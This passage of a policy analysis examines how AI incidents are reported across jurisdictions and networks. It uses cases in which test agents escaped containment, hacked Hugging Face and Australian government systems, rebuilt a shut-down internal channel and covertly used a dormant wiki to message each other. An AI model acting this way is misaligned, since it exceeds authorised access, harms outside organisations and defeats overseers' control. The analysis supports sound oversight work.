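Fischer and Presta find no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report a breakout. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is hard to apply when an agent acted by itself, because it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation.

The White House has so far relied on announcements. Its task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's visa disclosure in October by saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. According to Hoefer, the task force held its first formal meeting within days and asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to work out how developers should report incidents to federal officials. The task force is considering a broad range of incidents, including breaches, hacks and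 jailbreaks (in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards).

The demand has the shortest deadline of any of these rules, but "immediately" could mean right after the event, after its discovery or after the company is sure. No statute penalizes a company for not reporting. A company may comply anyway because it wants federal contracts or fears what the White House might do next, though that pressure works best on American companies.

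The day after the meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices, which are more detailed than the task force's demand and much broader than the state laws. The practices cover control incidents that harm no outsider, and the agencies have also set up channels for reporting near misses. The agencies advise developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did and keep logs that nobody can alter without detection. Developers should then find the root cause, write up what happened and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

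Developers can ignore all of this without penalty. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. By the end of November, when Fischer and Presta wrote, Washington still had no clear legal duty to accompany these commitments.

### How the rules apply to Hugging Face

The table shows what each rule would have made of the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's agents committed during an internal test.

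| Rule | First report due | Recipient | Does the breach count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | disputed, but OpenAI reported it |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case | no, according to state officials |
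| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | state authorities | probably not, since the definition is essentially California's |
| China's content rules | promptly | Cyberspace Administration and other departments | no |
| White House demand | immediately | federal officials | yes, but the demand came in October |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | voluntary | the three agencies | yes, as a control incident, but they too came in October |

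GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, relays the California officials' view that the breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. The breach caused no injury or catastrophic damage, so it did not fit the categories that require either. The deception category is harder to apply. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* describes how copies of the model turned an internal software tool into a shared message board and rebuilt it within two days of OpenAI shutting it down. This certainly evaded a control, but it is less clear whether it deceived OpenAI or showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

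In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether it had to.

Küsters thinks the breach likely falls outside the Act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and on this reading Article 55 binds only developers of models already on the market. The test was internal, and OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible was a research model it never released. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding capability tests before release.

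The harm may also have been too small. The OECD incident monitor's entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records that the attack compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure but that the agents stole no customer data. Fischer and Presta say this arguably falls short of every item on the Article 3(49) list. The most plausible item is serious harm to property. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, the seriousness of such harm would depend partly on how permanent the damage is. That guidance interprets the same definition, though it is not about Article 55. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, so permanent damage would be hard to show.

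Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue instead that the breach was reportable, though future ones may not be. The strongest support for this view is that the research model did not act alone. The European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a special copy, but the Code treats versions with different tools or weaker safeguards as versions of the same model, so it would be difficult to present the test copy as an unreleased model.

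*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* offers another argument, that the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were certainly real-world systems. This argument seems weaker, because that limit is meant for a company that deliberately tests a system outside the laboratory to gather data, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its test inside. Still, it would be strange if a developer that let a laboratory test escape kept an exemption that it would have lost by planning a careful field trial.

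The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, and the Code sets a separate five-day limit for reporting them. Neither text binds a court, so a judge who read Article 3(49) literally could find that the Commission had added a type of harm that Parliament did not list.

The pre-market exemption is a poor defence in this case because a released model was involved, so the harm threshold is the better defence. OpenAI has not needed either defence because it reported the incident. If only the unreleased model had taken part, the argument for a duty to report would be much weaker, and a developer's most capable model usually stays unreleased for some time.

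### What OpenAI left unreported

OpenAI's treatment of two other incidents suggests that it interprets the reporting duty narrowly. Independent security researchers said that in May its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

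In the other incident, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found it, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. The Next Web, relying on a Reuters report, wrote that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but Euractiv wrote that it had not. Both outlets link their accounts to the Commission's warning that incident reporting is "not just a tick-box", so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the Commission was discussing. The Commission would not say when the report it had received was sent, so outsiders cannot judge the delay.

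In the wiki case, the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable damage, so under the harm test none of the Code's four deadlines obviously applies. Yet a regulator would presumably like to hear early about agents setting up a communication channel on somebody else's website, before a similar channel is used for something worse. OpenAI announced an internal framework in mid-September to speed up its reporting of such cases, though the company can change that framework itself.

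### The AI Office's investigation

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face breach. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

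*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) then reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. These were Hugging Face, in OpenAI's case, and the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered during testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the Euronews report, states that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

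Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, did not name the two companies but said the requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot escape. These topics have more to do with preventing further escapes than with whether anyone reported the earlier one on time.

The investigation could still produce the first official view on whether the Act covers a laboratory test that goes wrong. The companies may argue that it doesn't, and that the AI Office therefore has no right to ask about it. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. These could help it learn of incidents like the wiki one, which the developer's own monitoring missed.

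### Telling the country where the harm happened

None of these rules clearly requires a developer to tell an affected foreign country directly. The "national competent authorities" in Article 55 are those of EU member states. If a model sold in Europe caused deaths at a hospital in Brazil, the Act might require its developer to inform EU authorities, but it would not require anyone to inform the Brazilian government.

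An incident report can go to officials far from the harm. OpenAI, an American company, told European officials about a break-in at Hugging Face, another American company, because OpenAI sells models in Europe. The EU law that prompted the report would not have helped a victim's government outside the EU.

California's 24-hour rule comes closest to an exception. It requires developers to report to an appropriate authority with jurisdiction, which could conceivably be a foreign police force if the people in danger were abroad. But it applies only when a critical safety incident puts lives at imminent risk, and a developer could reasonably think that calling the police in California was enough.

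The victim has no stronger right to be notified than its government does. Article 55 and the state laws require the developer to report to public authorities, but not to the organisation that its agent entered. Data protection law can require notice to the people affected when a breach exposes personal data, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported rogue attacks did not expose any.

The Medicare case would probably have fallen outside all of these duties, since OpenAI did not intend to release the model and the agent injured nobody. If the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches had applied, OpenAI would have had to send its first report to Brussels by 17 August at the latest, because it had an internal record of the intrusion by 12 August. That deadline was 24 days before it emailed Services Australia.

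A country can require every developer that offers a model in its market to report incidents to it directly, as the EU has done. This is harder for a small country, because a developer can leave its market with little loss. If many countries do this, a developer with one faulty model will have to file many reports, with different triggers and deadlines, while its engineers are trying to stop the fault.

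For now, a developer that wants the EU to warn other countries can use the part of the first report where it recommends actions to the authorities. It could recommend, for example, that the AI Office contact Brazil. Article 55 does not require the developer to make that recommendation or the AI Office to follow it.

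## Linking scattered reports and deciding when to alert other countries

An official who receives an incident report has to identify the model and look for similar reports elsewhere before deciding whether to alert other governments.

### Naming the model

Suppose a bank in Kenya and a hospital in Chile each report that an AI assistant sent confidential files to the wrong people. The bank names its own chatbot and the hospital names its software supplier, so neither report shows whether the two products use the same model. If they do, the reports may describe the same fault.

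Even a model's name can be too vague to identify the version involved. Developers commonly offer a general name that points to the newest version, so the model inside a product can change without the deployer doing anything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends logging the exact version identifier along with the system's inputs, outputs and settings, and keeping a time-stamped history of updates, fine-tuning and changes to safeguards and tools. With both records, an investigator can check whether the problem began with the developer's update or with a change the deployer made.

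CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed that reports include documents describing the system, the model and the data. A European Commission form instead identifies a product by its EU database number, serial or batch number and software versions. A batch number is useful for finding every copy of a faulty machine, but two companies' products have unrelated numbers even if they run on the same model.

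The same paper suggests that the receiving authority give each initial report an ID, which the reporter then quotes in every follow-up so that an update isn't mistaken for a second incident. The ID doesn't help if a developer reports one incident to authorities in both Brussels and Sacramento, because each would issue its own. A simple fix would be to add a field for other authorities' reference numbers.

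### What the OECD form records

The closest thing to an international reporting form comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out 29 criteria for describing an incident. They drew 88 candidates from a scheme for classifying AI systems, two incident databases and a portal for product recalls, kept the ten that appeared in at least three of these four sources, and added nineteen to fill gaps.

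Only seven of the criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, supporting material, severity, type of harm, and information about the person reporting. The optional criteria include most of what an official would need to link two reports:

- the date and country of the incident
- the name and version of the AI system or product
- the organisation that developed or deployed it
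- whether the incident is linked to the AI model, and how
- whether several AI systems interacted
- steps to reproduce the incident

A reporter could complete every mandatory field on the form without saying which system failed, when or where. The form has no field for the base model, and it has only one box for the name of the "system" or "product", so one person may enter the model and another the app. The developer and deployer also go in one box, although they may be different companies on different continents.

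Keeping the form this loose lets anyone use it, including members of the public who have no way of knowing a version number. Rejecting their reports would lose valuable evidence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. It would be better to require the model's version and base from developers and deployers, and let everyone else answer "unknown". Perset and colleagues allow for this, since they expect some authorities to make more criteria mandatory.

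### Tracing a model nobody has named

A deployer may not know which base model its supplier started from. For open-weight models, the usual place to look is the model's page on a sharing platform such as Hugging Face, where the uploader can declare the base. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) points out that this declaration is optional and that no mechanism exists to check it. An entry can be wrong without bad intent, for example when a third party re-uploads the model and leaves the field blank.

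Investigators need to know which model came first. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent model's weaknesses, but a weakness that first appears during fine-tuning does not affect the parent. If investigators mistake the child for the parent, they will warn the wrong users.

Ogawa and colleagues propose a way to recover the order without seeing the weights. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to the examples it trained on, and its descendants inherit that increase. The method compares these probabilities across a set of models to infer a likely family tree. In tests on 25 trees, it identified the right parent 74% of the time when given the actual fine-tuning examples, compared with at most 17% for guessing. But the researchers assumed that the investigator has every model in the tree and knows which tasks were used for fine-tuning. In an emergency, an investigator may have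 only one suspicious chatbot and not know which tasks were used.

Other methods need different evidence. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares models' weights, and its method correctly sorted ten public versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 into three related and seven unrelated ones. The method's score shows that two models share ancestry but not which is the parent, and outsiders cannot use it if the weights are secret. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the tokens, or pieces of text, that models tend to produce. When it misses the documented base model, it picks a close relative from the same developer, such as a model from the next generation. A warning based on such a result might name the wrong model but still reach a company that can help.

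Some of this research also depends on the records it is meant to replace. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the uploader's declaration on Hugging Face as the most reliable record of a model's origin. These methods can narrow the search for a base model, but the search would be unnecessary if suppliers told their customers the base model and version in advance.

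Identifying an agent can be harder still, because its victim may have no contract with anyone involved. A volunteer who maintained the software library matplotlib rejected code from an AI agent calling itself "MJ Rathbun". In February 2026 the agent researched him and published a post accusing him of bias. Gomez and colleagues record that no one identified the agent's operator or its underlying model. Agents could state their operator and a contact address in their web requests, as many search engines' crawlers do. This would help with accidents at well-run companies, but an attacker could omit or forge these details.

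Developers can also search their old logs for incidents described by others. OpenAI found the Australian intrusions this way after the Hugging Face breach. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A good description of one incident can therefore be worth sending to every developer. It should include the address of the affected server, distinctive commands or file names, and times in a stated time zone, since Australian and American accounts of the Medicare intrusion differ by a day.

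A log search fails if the developer has deleted the records or never had them. With an open-weight model, whoever runs each copy holds the records. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer would have no usage logs to search.

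### Counting reports together

Once reports name the model, an office that collects them from several countries can notice a problem that each country would reasonably ignore. Suppose five countries each normally receive one report a week about a particular kind of failure in one model, and this week each receives three.

A Poisson model gives the probability of such counts if nothing has changed. It applies to events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. For one country, λ is 1, and the probability of three or more reports is

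1 − e^(−1) (1 + 1 + 1/2) ≈ 0.08.

A country would see a week like this about four times a year by chance, so an official could reasonably ignore it. Together, the five countries have 15 reports against an expected 5. The probability of 15 or more in a week by chance is about 0.0002, or roughly once every 85 years.

This calculation assumes that the normal rate is known, that each report describes a different event, and that one report does not prompt another. The results change a great deal when these assumptions fail:

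| What happened | Count | Expected | Probability of at least that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 15 | 5 | 0.0002 |
| News coverage doubled reporting everywhere | 15 | 10 | 0.08 |
| Two of the events were each reported in all five countries | 7 separate events | 5 | 0.24 |
| Only a third of reports ever name the model | 5 | 1.7 | 0.03 |

In the second row, a newspaper story has prompted people to report failures they would otherwise have ignored. The model may be behaving exactly as before. The third row shows double counting. Ten of the fifteen reports describe the same two events, so there are seven separate events, a normal number for a week. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists as unsettled whether repeated failures, or one model's failures in many deployments, count as one incident or several. Countries that count differently can't simply add their totals.

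In the last row, the rise is real but the office can see only part of it. Alerting at a probability of 0.03 would produce more than one false alarm a year, so the office might well wait another week. Leaving the model's name optional can therefore delay a warning even if every country shares its reports promptly.

An office that watches many models will also see more high counts by chance. If it checks 1,000 combinations of model and failure type each week, all with the rates in this example, a threshold of 15 reports will produce a false alarm about every four or five weeks. Even a real rise doesn't prove that the model has got worse, because more people may be using it. The developer could settle this by sharing how many requests the model handled. An unusually high count is a good reason to ask for that figure and a log search, but not to tell hospitals to switch the model off.

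### Eight questions for deciding whether to escalate

Gomez and colleagues turned the decision about involving other countries into a series of eight questions. The answers lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means mobilising an international response, "alert" means providing information or support, and "discard" means taking no international action. Someone assessing an incident works through the questions in order:

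1. **Did AI help cause the incident?** If not, discard it. If it did, continue, even if confidence is low, while investigators look for more evidence.
2. **Is the AI system in scope?** The framework proposes no exclusions, not even for military systems.
3. **Is this one of three emergencies?** They are expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the uncontained theft of a model's weights, if the model would make serious misuse much easier; and a developer without a confirmed ability to correct or shut down its system. Escalate any of these immediately, without waiting for harm.
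4. **Is the incident part of a pattern?** If it shares a cause with a recent incident, assess their combined harm. The time limit is about 30 days for a shared technical cause such as the same model, 60 days for similar uses or affected groups, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models.
5. **Is the harm severe?** First check that it belongs to a recognised category, such as physical harm or loss of privacy. Then escalate if it reaches level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale.
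6. **Does it cross borders?** Escalate if harm has occurred in at least two jurisdictions. If harm is still spreading across borders, escalate if stopping it requires action abroad or if it is irreversible. Otherwise, send an alert.
7. **Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?** If so, escalate, even if the incident itself has stopped spreading.
8. **Was it a serious near miss?** Send an alert if the harm would have been severe and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. Otherwise, discard it.

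The Medicare intrusion shows how much the outcome depends on who answers the questions. Services Australia knew about one break-in with little apparent harm and had no reason to suspect a pattern or harm abroad, so it would probably have reached "discard". OpenAI eventually knew about four Australian systems and Hugging Face. The Medicare intrusion came 28 days before Hugging Face's announcement, so OpenAI could have grouped the two under the 30-day limit if it regarded its weakly monitored tests as their common cause. The sixth question would then have led to "escalate", because there was harm in both Australia and the United States.

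The time limits can also separate incidents that belong together. Anthropic's model filed visa applications in May and again in August. If the cause was technical, an assessor following the 30-day rule would treat the two incidents as unrelated. It would be safer to use the time limits to decide how far back a routine search should go, and to let investigators ignore the limits when they find a shared cause.

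The sixth question has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it would require escalating a chatbot's mistake that cost one customer in Spain and another in Peru a small refund. People use popular models in nearly every country, so many minor faults would qualify.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the questions to ten incidents and to variations in which they changed some of the facts. Five cases ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in a discard.

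| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | severity |
| Grok's sexualised images | Escalate | harm in at least twelve jurisdictions |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed a database with about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | serious near miss |
| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm among users | Escalate | irreversible harm across borders |
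| The "MJ Rathbun" agent publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | hazard that could recur elsewhere |
| Police in India disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | no confirmed AI involvement |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not in the chain of causes |
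| Russian military intelligence ran an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate | combined severity |
| A Russian-linked network planted false articles for AI models to train on | Escalate | severity |

Some of these outcomes do not follow from the written procedure. Gomez and colleagues discarded the military case because of a military exclusion, although the second question includes no exclusions. They acknowledge that it would otherwise have been the most severe case in the set. In the "MJ Rathbun" case, they judged that the developer could still intervene, although nobody knew who the developer was. The third question requires a *confirmed* ability to intervene, so a literal reading would lead to escalation. Applying the procedure as written to both cases would result in seven escalations, one alert and two discards.

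The ricin case is less clear. The first question allows an assessor to keep a doubtful case open while looking for evidence, but this one was discarded because involvement was unconfirmed. Gomez and colleagues raise the possibility of a separate "hold for investigation" outcome. That seems worth adding, since a suspected weapons plot is a bad case to close for lack of a chat log that only the police or the developer can obtain.

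The exercise identified four reasons why existing rules might miss serious incidents:

- **They wait for confirmed harm.** A developer may see that someone has stolen its model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them.
- **They assess incidents one at a time.** Each Grok image might rate as a moderate harm, while thousands of them an hour amount to a severe one.
- **They use legal terms that are hard to apply quickly.** An engineer cannot readily test whether an event infringed EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.
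- **They expect a distinct event.** OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This condition has no obvious start or end.

For the last problem, Gomez and colleagues recommend copying how banks treat fraud. A bank expects some fraud every week and raises the alarm when losses exceed a set limit. An AI company could likewise report an unusual rise in signs of distress, but companies would first have to measure those signs in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic currently publish figures for different, partly overlapping problems.

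Ten cases are enough to reveal these faults, because a single counterexample can show that a rule doesn't work as written, but they can't show how often the procedure would be wrong. The researchers chose the cases to cover different kinds of incident and did the assessments themselves, with no independent answers to check them against. The last two cases also overlap, since the planted articles were part of the wider Russian campaign. Even if ten randomly chosen cases had all come out right, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

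A more useful test would give the same files to officials in several countries, with only the information each would have had at the time, and compare their answers. It should include this summer's agent break-ins, which happened after Gomez and colleagues published the framework in April.

### Rules from health, nuclear safety and finance

Governments already have rules for warning one another about other kinds of danger. The International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, are the most developed. Each country has an office that assesses unusual health events by asking four questions:

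- Is the event's impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment. It must always report cases of smallpox, wild poliovirus, SARS and new subtypes of human influenza. It does not have to establish the cause first. The WHO decides separately whether to declare an international emergency.

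A similar rule for AI would have applied to the Medicare intrusion. The harm was small, but it was unusual for an agent to break into a government website without instructions, and the same developer was running agents that could reach other countries' systems. Those are two yes answers, so nobody would have had to prove serious damage. The three emergencies in Gomez and colleagues' third question work much like the list of diseases. However, a health ministry can often find an outbreak through its own hospitals and laboratories, whereas Australia learned about the Medicare intrusion from the company responsible.

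The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident dates from 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. It covers accidents that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The state responsible for the facility must promptly notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, even if a company under its jurisdiction runs the facility. A similar convention for AI would make the United States responsible for passing on a warning about an OpenAI or Anthropic model, so the developer would not have to find the right office in every country.

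The nuclear rule works partly because there are few reactors and radiation can be measured from a distance. Swedish instruments detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. An AI fault leaves no equivalent trace for a neighbouring country to detect, so a government that stayed silent would be harder to catch. Identifying which countries "may be affected" is also difficult when anyone can reach the model over the internet. The developer's customer list would identify some of them, but it would not have included the Medicare portal.

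The EU's financial rules are the best precedent for grouping incidents. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms must combine IT incidents that share a root cause over a rolling six-month period. They assess the total against the thresholds for a major incident, which include more than 100,000 affected clients, over 24 hours of disruption, effects in at least two EU countries and costs above €100,000. A bank therefore can't avoid reporting a recurring fault by treating each occurrence as minor.

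Six months is far longer than the 30 days that Gomez and colleagues allow for a technical cause, and long enough to connect the visa applications from May and August. But each firm groups only its own incidents. If ten banks each have one minor failure caused by the same AI model, no bank has a second incident to group with its own. A supervisor would have to group incidents across firms, and would need to know which model each firm used.

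### Missed alarms and too many alerts

Any rule for alerting other countries must trade missed incidents against needless alerts. Suppose authorities receive 1,000 AI incident reports a year, and ten of them need an international response. A procedure that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 will produce about 59 alerts, of which only about one in seven will be warranted. A stricter procedure might wrongly flag only 1% but catch seven of the ten. About two in five of its alerts would be warranted, but it would miss three serious incidents instead of one.

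The better choice depends on what people would do in response to an alert. Searching logs for a particular address might take a technical team in each country a few hours, while suspending a model that hospitals rely on could harm patients. It makes sense to request a log search on weak evidence, as the health regulations allow for notifications, but to require much stronger evidence before calling for a suspension.

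Gomez and colleagues separate alerts from escalation, but their procedure uses alerts only for near misses and a narrow group of spreading harms. Minor harm in two countries goes straight to escalation. Adding a minimum severity to the sixth question would fix this, because mild cross-border harm would then lead to an alert and serious harm would lead to an international response.

Too many alerts are dangerous because people stop reading them. To prevent this, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* advises companies to merge duplicates and rank alerts by priority in their own monitoring. It adds that any rule for suppressing alerts should be open to audit and never hide severe cases or new kinds of anomaly. An international office could follow the same advice. It would also need to tell recipients when a suspicion turns out to be wrong, or some may keep a harmless model switched off and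 take the next alert less seriously.

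## Reaching the right people through CERT networks

When an official alerts another country, someone there has to read the alert and know what to do with it. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs, also called CSIRTs) already receive foreign warnings about hacking and malicious software. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025) lists 145 countries that had a national team in August 2025, about three-quarters of the UN's members. Coverage was 96% in Europe and 87% in Asia, but 71% in the Americas, 59% in Africa and 43% in Oceania. In Africa, an association of African teams can step in when nobody else is available to handle an incident.

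### The route from one country to another

Suppose an American developer discovers that its agent has entered a hospital's server in Kenya, and tells the US cyber agency CISA. The warning would normally go through these steps:

1. CISA looks up Kenya's national team. Many teams publish their phone number, email address, encryption key and working hours, often in a standard format called RFC 2350, along with a description of whom they serve.
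2. CISA sends the server's address, the times of the intrusion and the commands the agent ran. It adds a label that limits who else may read the message.
3. The Kenyan team acknowledges the message, usually with a case number. If CISA hears nothing, it phones.
4. The Kenyan team works out who runs the server and forwards the warning to the hospital.
5. The hospital checks its own records, and the Kenyan team passes the findings back.

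Notification speed depends on how often people check their messages. If a team reads its inbox once a day, a message waits 12 hours on average and 24 at worst. Three such inboxes in a row, at CISA, the Kenyan team and the hospital, would add a day and a half on average before anyone did any work. A listed contact therefore needs someone on duty at all hours. Services Australia had a centre staffed around the clock, but OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went to a different inbox.

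*Global Incident Response* (Droz, 2022), a talk by a veteran incident responder, describes a real warning that took this route. On 27 August 2011, a Gmail user in Iran posted on a forum that the Chrome browser was showing a strange alert. Germany's national team noticed the post and found that someone was impersonating Gmail with a false certificate, a digital file that is supposed to prove a website's identity. The certificate came from a Dutch company, DigiNotar, so the German team handed the case to the Dutch government's team, which contacted DigiNotar and Google.

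DigiNotar played the matter down. The Dutch government hired a forensics firm, Fox-IT, which found that the intruders had broken in about two months earlier and compromised the whole company. The government's websites relied on DigiNotar's certificates. When Microsoft decided to stop trusting them, it delayed the change in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request, so that public services would not all stop working at once.

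Droz says the German team called the Dutch one because they knew each other. No contract required the call. The people whose email was at risk, mostly in Iran, were the only ones left out, because most Western teams feared that contacting them would violate sanctions.

### From the Morris worm to FIRST

The first CERT was created in response to a failure to pass on warnings. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program that spread faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers, a sizeable share of the internet at the time. Administrators worked out how to stop it but struggled to tell one another, partly because many had disconnected from the network they needed to do so. The US defence research agency DARPA then funded the CERT as a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

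Other organisations set up their own teams, which had trouble coordinating with one another. In 1989 another worm, WANK, spread through NASA's network. FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* links that worm to the 1990 founding of FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams.

FIRST (2017) counted 387 member teams in 83 countries. By January 2026, it had more than 820 teams in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Members include national teams and teams at companies such as Google and Samsung, so an AI developer's security team can apply too.

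### Sponsors, visits and repeated dealings

A network of 820 teams has about 336,000 possible pairs, so most pairs will never have worked together. Members therefore vouch for newcomers. FIRST (2023) requires a candidate team to have two existing members as sponsors and to host a site visit.

After that, teams get to know each other mainly by meeting and working together. About 700 people attended FIRST's annual conference in Denver in June 2026. Alongside the conference, Carnegie Mellon organised the 21st annual technical meeting of national teams, which focused on the challenges of AI (Montenegro's Cybersecurity Agency, *Representatives of The Cybersecurity Agency at the annual Conference of FIRST*, 2026). Droz calls the resulting friendships the "beer-to-beer network". He advises teams to start with something small, such as taking down a fraudulent website, before they have to trust each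 other with something serious.

Droz supports this approach by citing the economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities could manage scarce water well through lasting cooperation without a central authority. Ostrom did not study computer security, so the better evidence is that teams with no formal agreement quickly passed cases like DigiNotar to each other.

Personal trust is weakened when people change jobs, and Dominioni and Hinkel name staff turnover as one cause of mistrust between national teams. Teams that nobody knows also get slower answers. Droz has heard African teams complain that big technology companies never reply to them, while the companies say the questions make no sense. He thinks the two sides often use the same words, such as "phishing", for different things. AI is likely to make this confusion worse. Even though both sides shared a language, OpenAI's email to Australia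 called a break-in by its own agent a "security vulnerability".

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Teams share more when they can control where the information goes next. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels for this, one of which has a stricter version. The last column of the table gives a possible use for each in an AI warning.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Possible use |
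|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | only the individual recipients | names of patients whose records an agent read |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | people in the recipient's organisation who need to know | details of how the agent got into that organisation's server |
| TLP:AMBER | the same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | server addresses for a national team to pass to hospitals |
| TLP:GREEN | the recipient's wider community, but not the public | commands and file names for security teams to search for |
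| TLP:CLEAR | anyone | advice for all users of the model |

The sender puts the label in the subject line or at the top of the text. A recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the sender first. For a national team, "clients" includes the organisations it serves, so the Kenyan team could forward an AMBER message to the hospital without asking.

AMBER would cause a problem one step earlier. If the developer sent CISA an AMBER message, CISA could share it with those it serves in the United States, but not normally with Kenya's team. CISA would have to ask the developer for permission, perhaps at the weekend. The developer can avoid this by writing in the original message that CISA may pass it to any affected country's national team.

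GREEN can also exclude people who need the information. Unless the sender defines "community", it means the cybersecurity and defence community. A hospital regulator or an AI safety institute might fall outside that group, so a sender who wants to reach them should name them.

The labels work as a promise between teams and have no legal force of their own. FIRST states that they are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. A RED label on OpenAI's email would not have stopped the Australian minister from tabling it in parliament.

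### The EU's network and its deadlines

FIRST is voluntary, whereas the EU has a network set up by law. Its CSIRTs network connects the teams of the member states and the team that protects the EU's own institutions, with the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA as secretariat. The NIS2 directive of 2022 requires important organisations in sectors such as health, energy, transport and public administration to report significant incidents to their national team or another competent authority. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. Article 23 sets three deadlines:

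- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, the organisation sends an early warning. It says whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.
- Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a first assessment of the severity and impact, with any technical traces of the intruder.
- Within one month of the 72-hour report, it sends a final report with the likely root cause and the measures it has taken. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead.

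The receiving office should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible. If the incident concerns two or more member states, the authorities must inform the other affected states and ENISA without undue delay. The EU AI Act's reporting duty does not include this onward notification.

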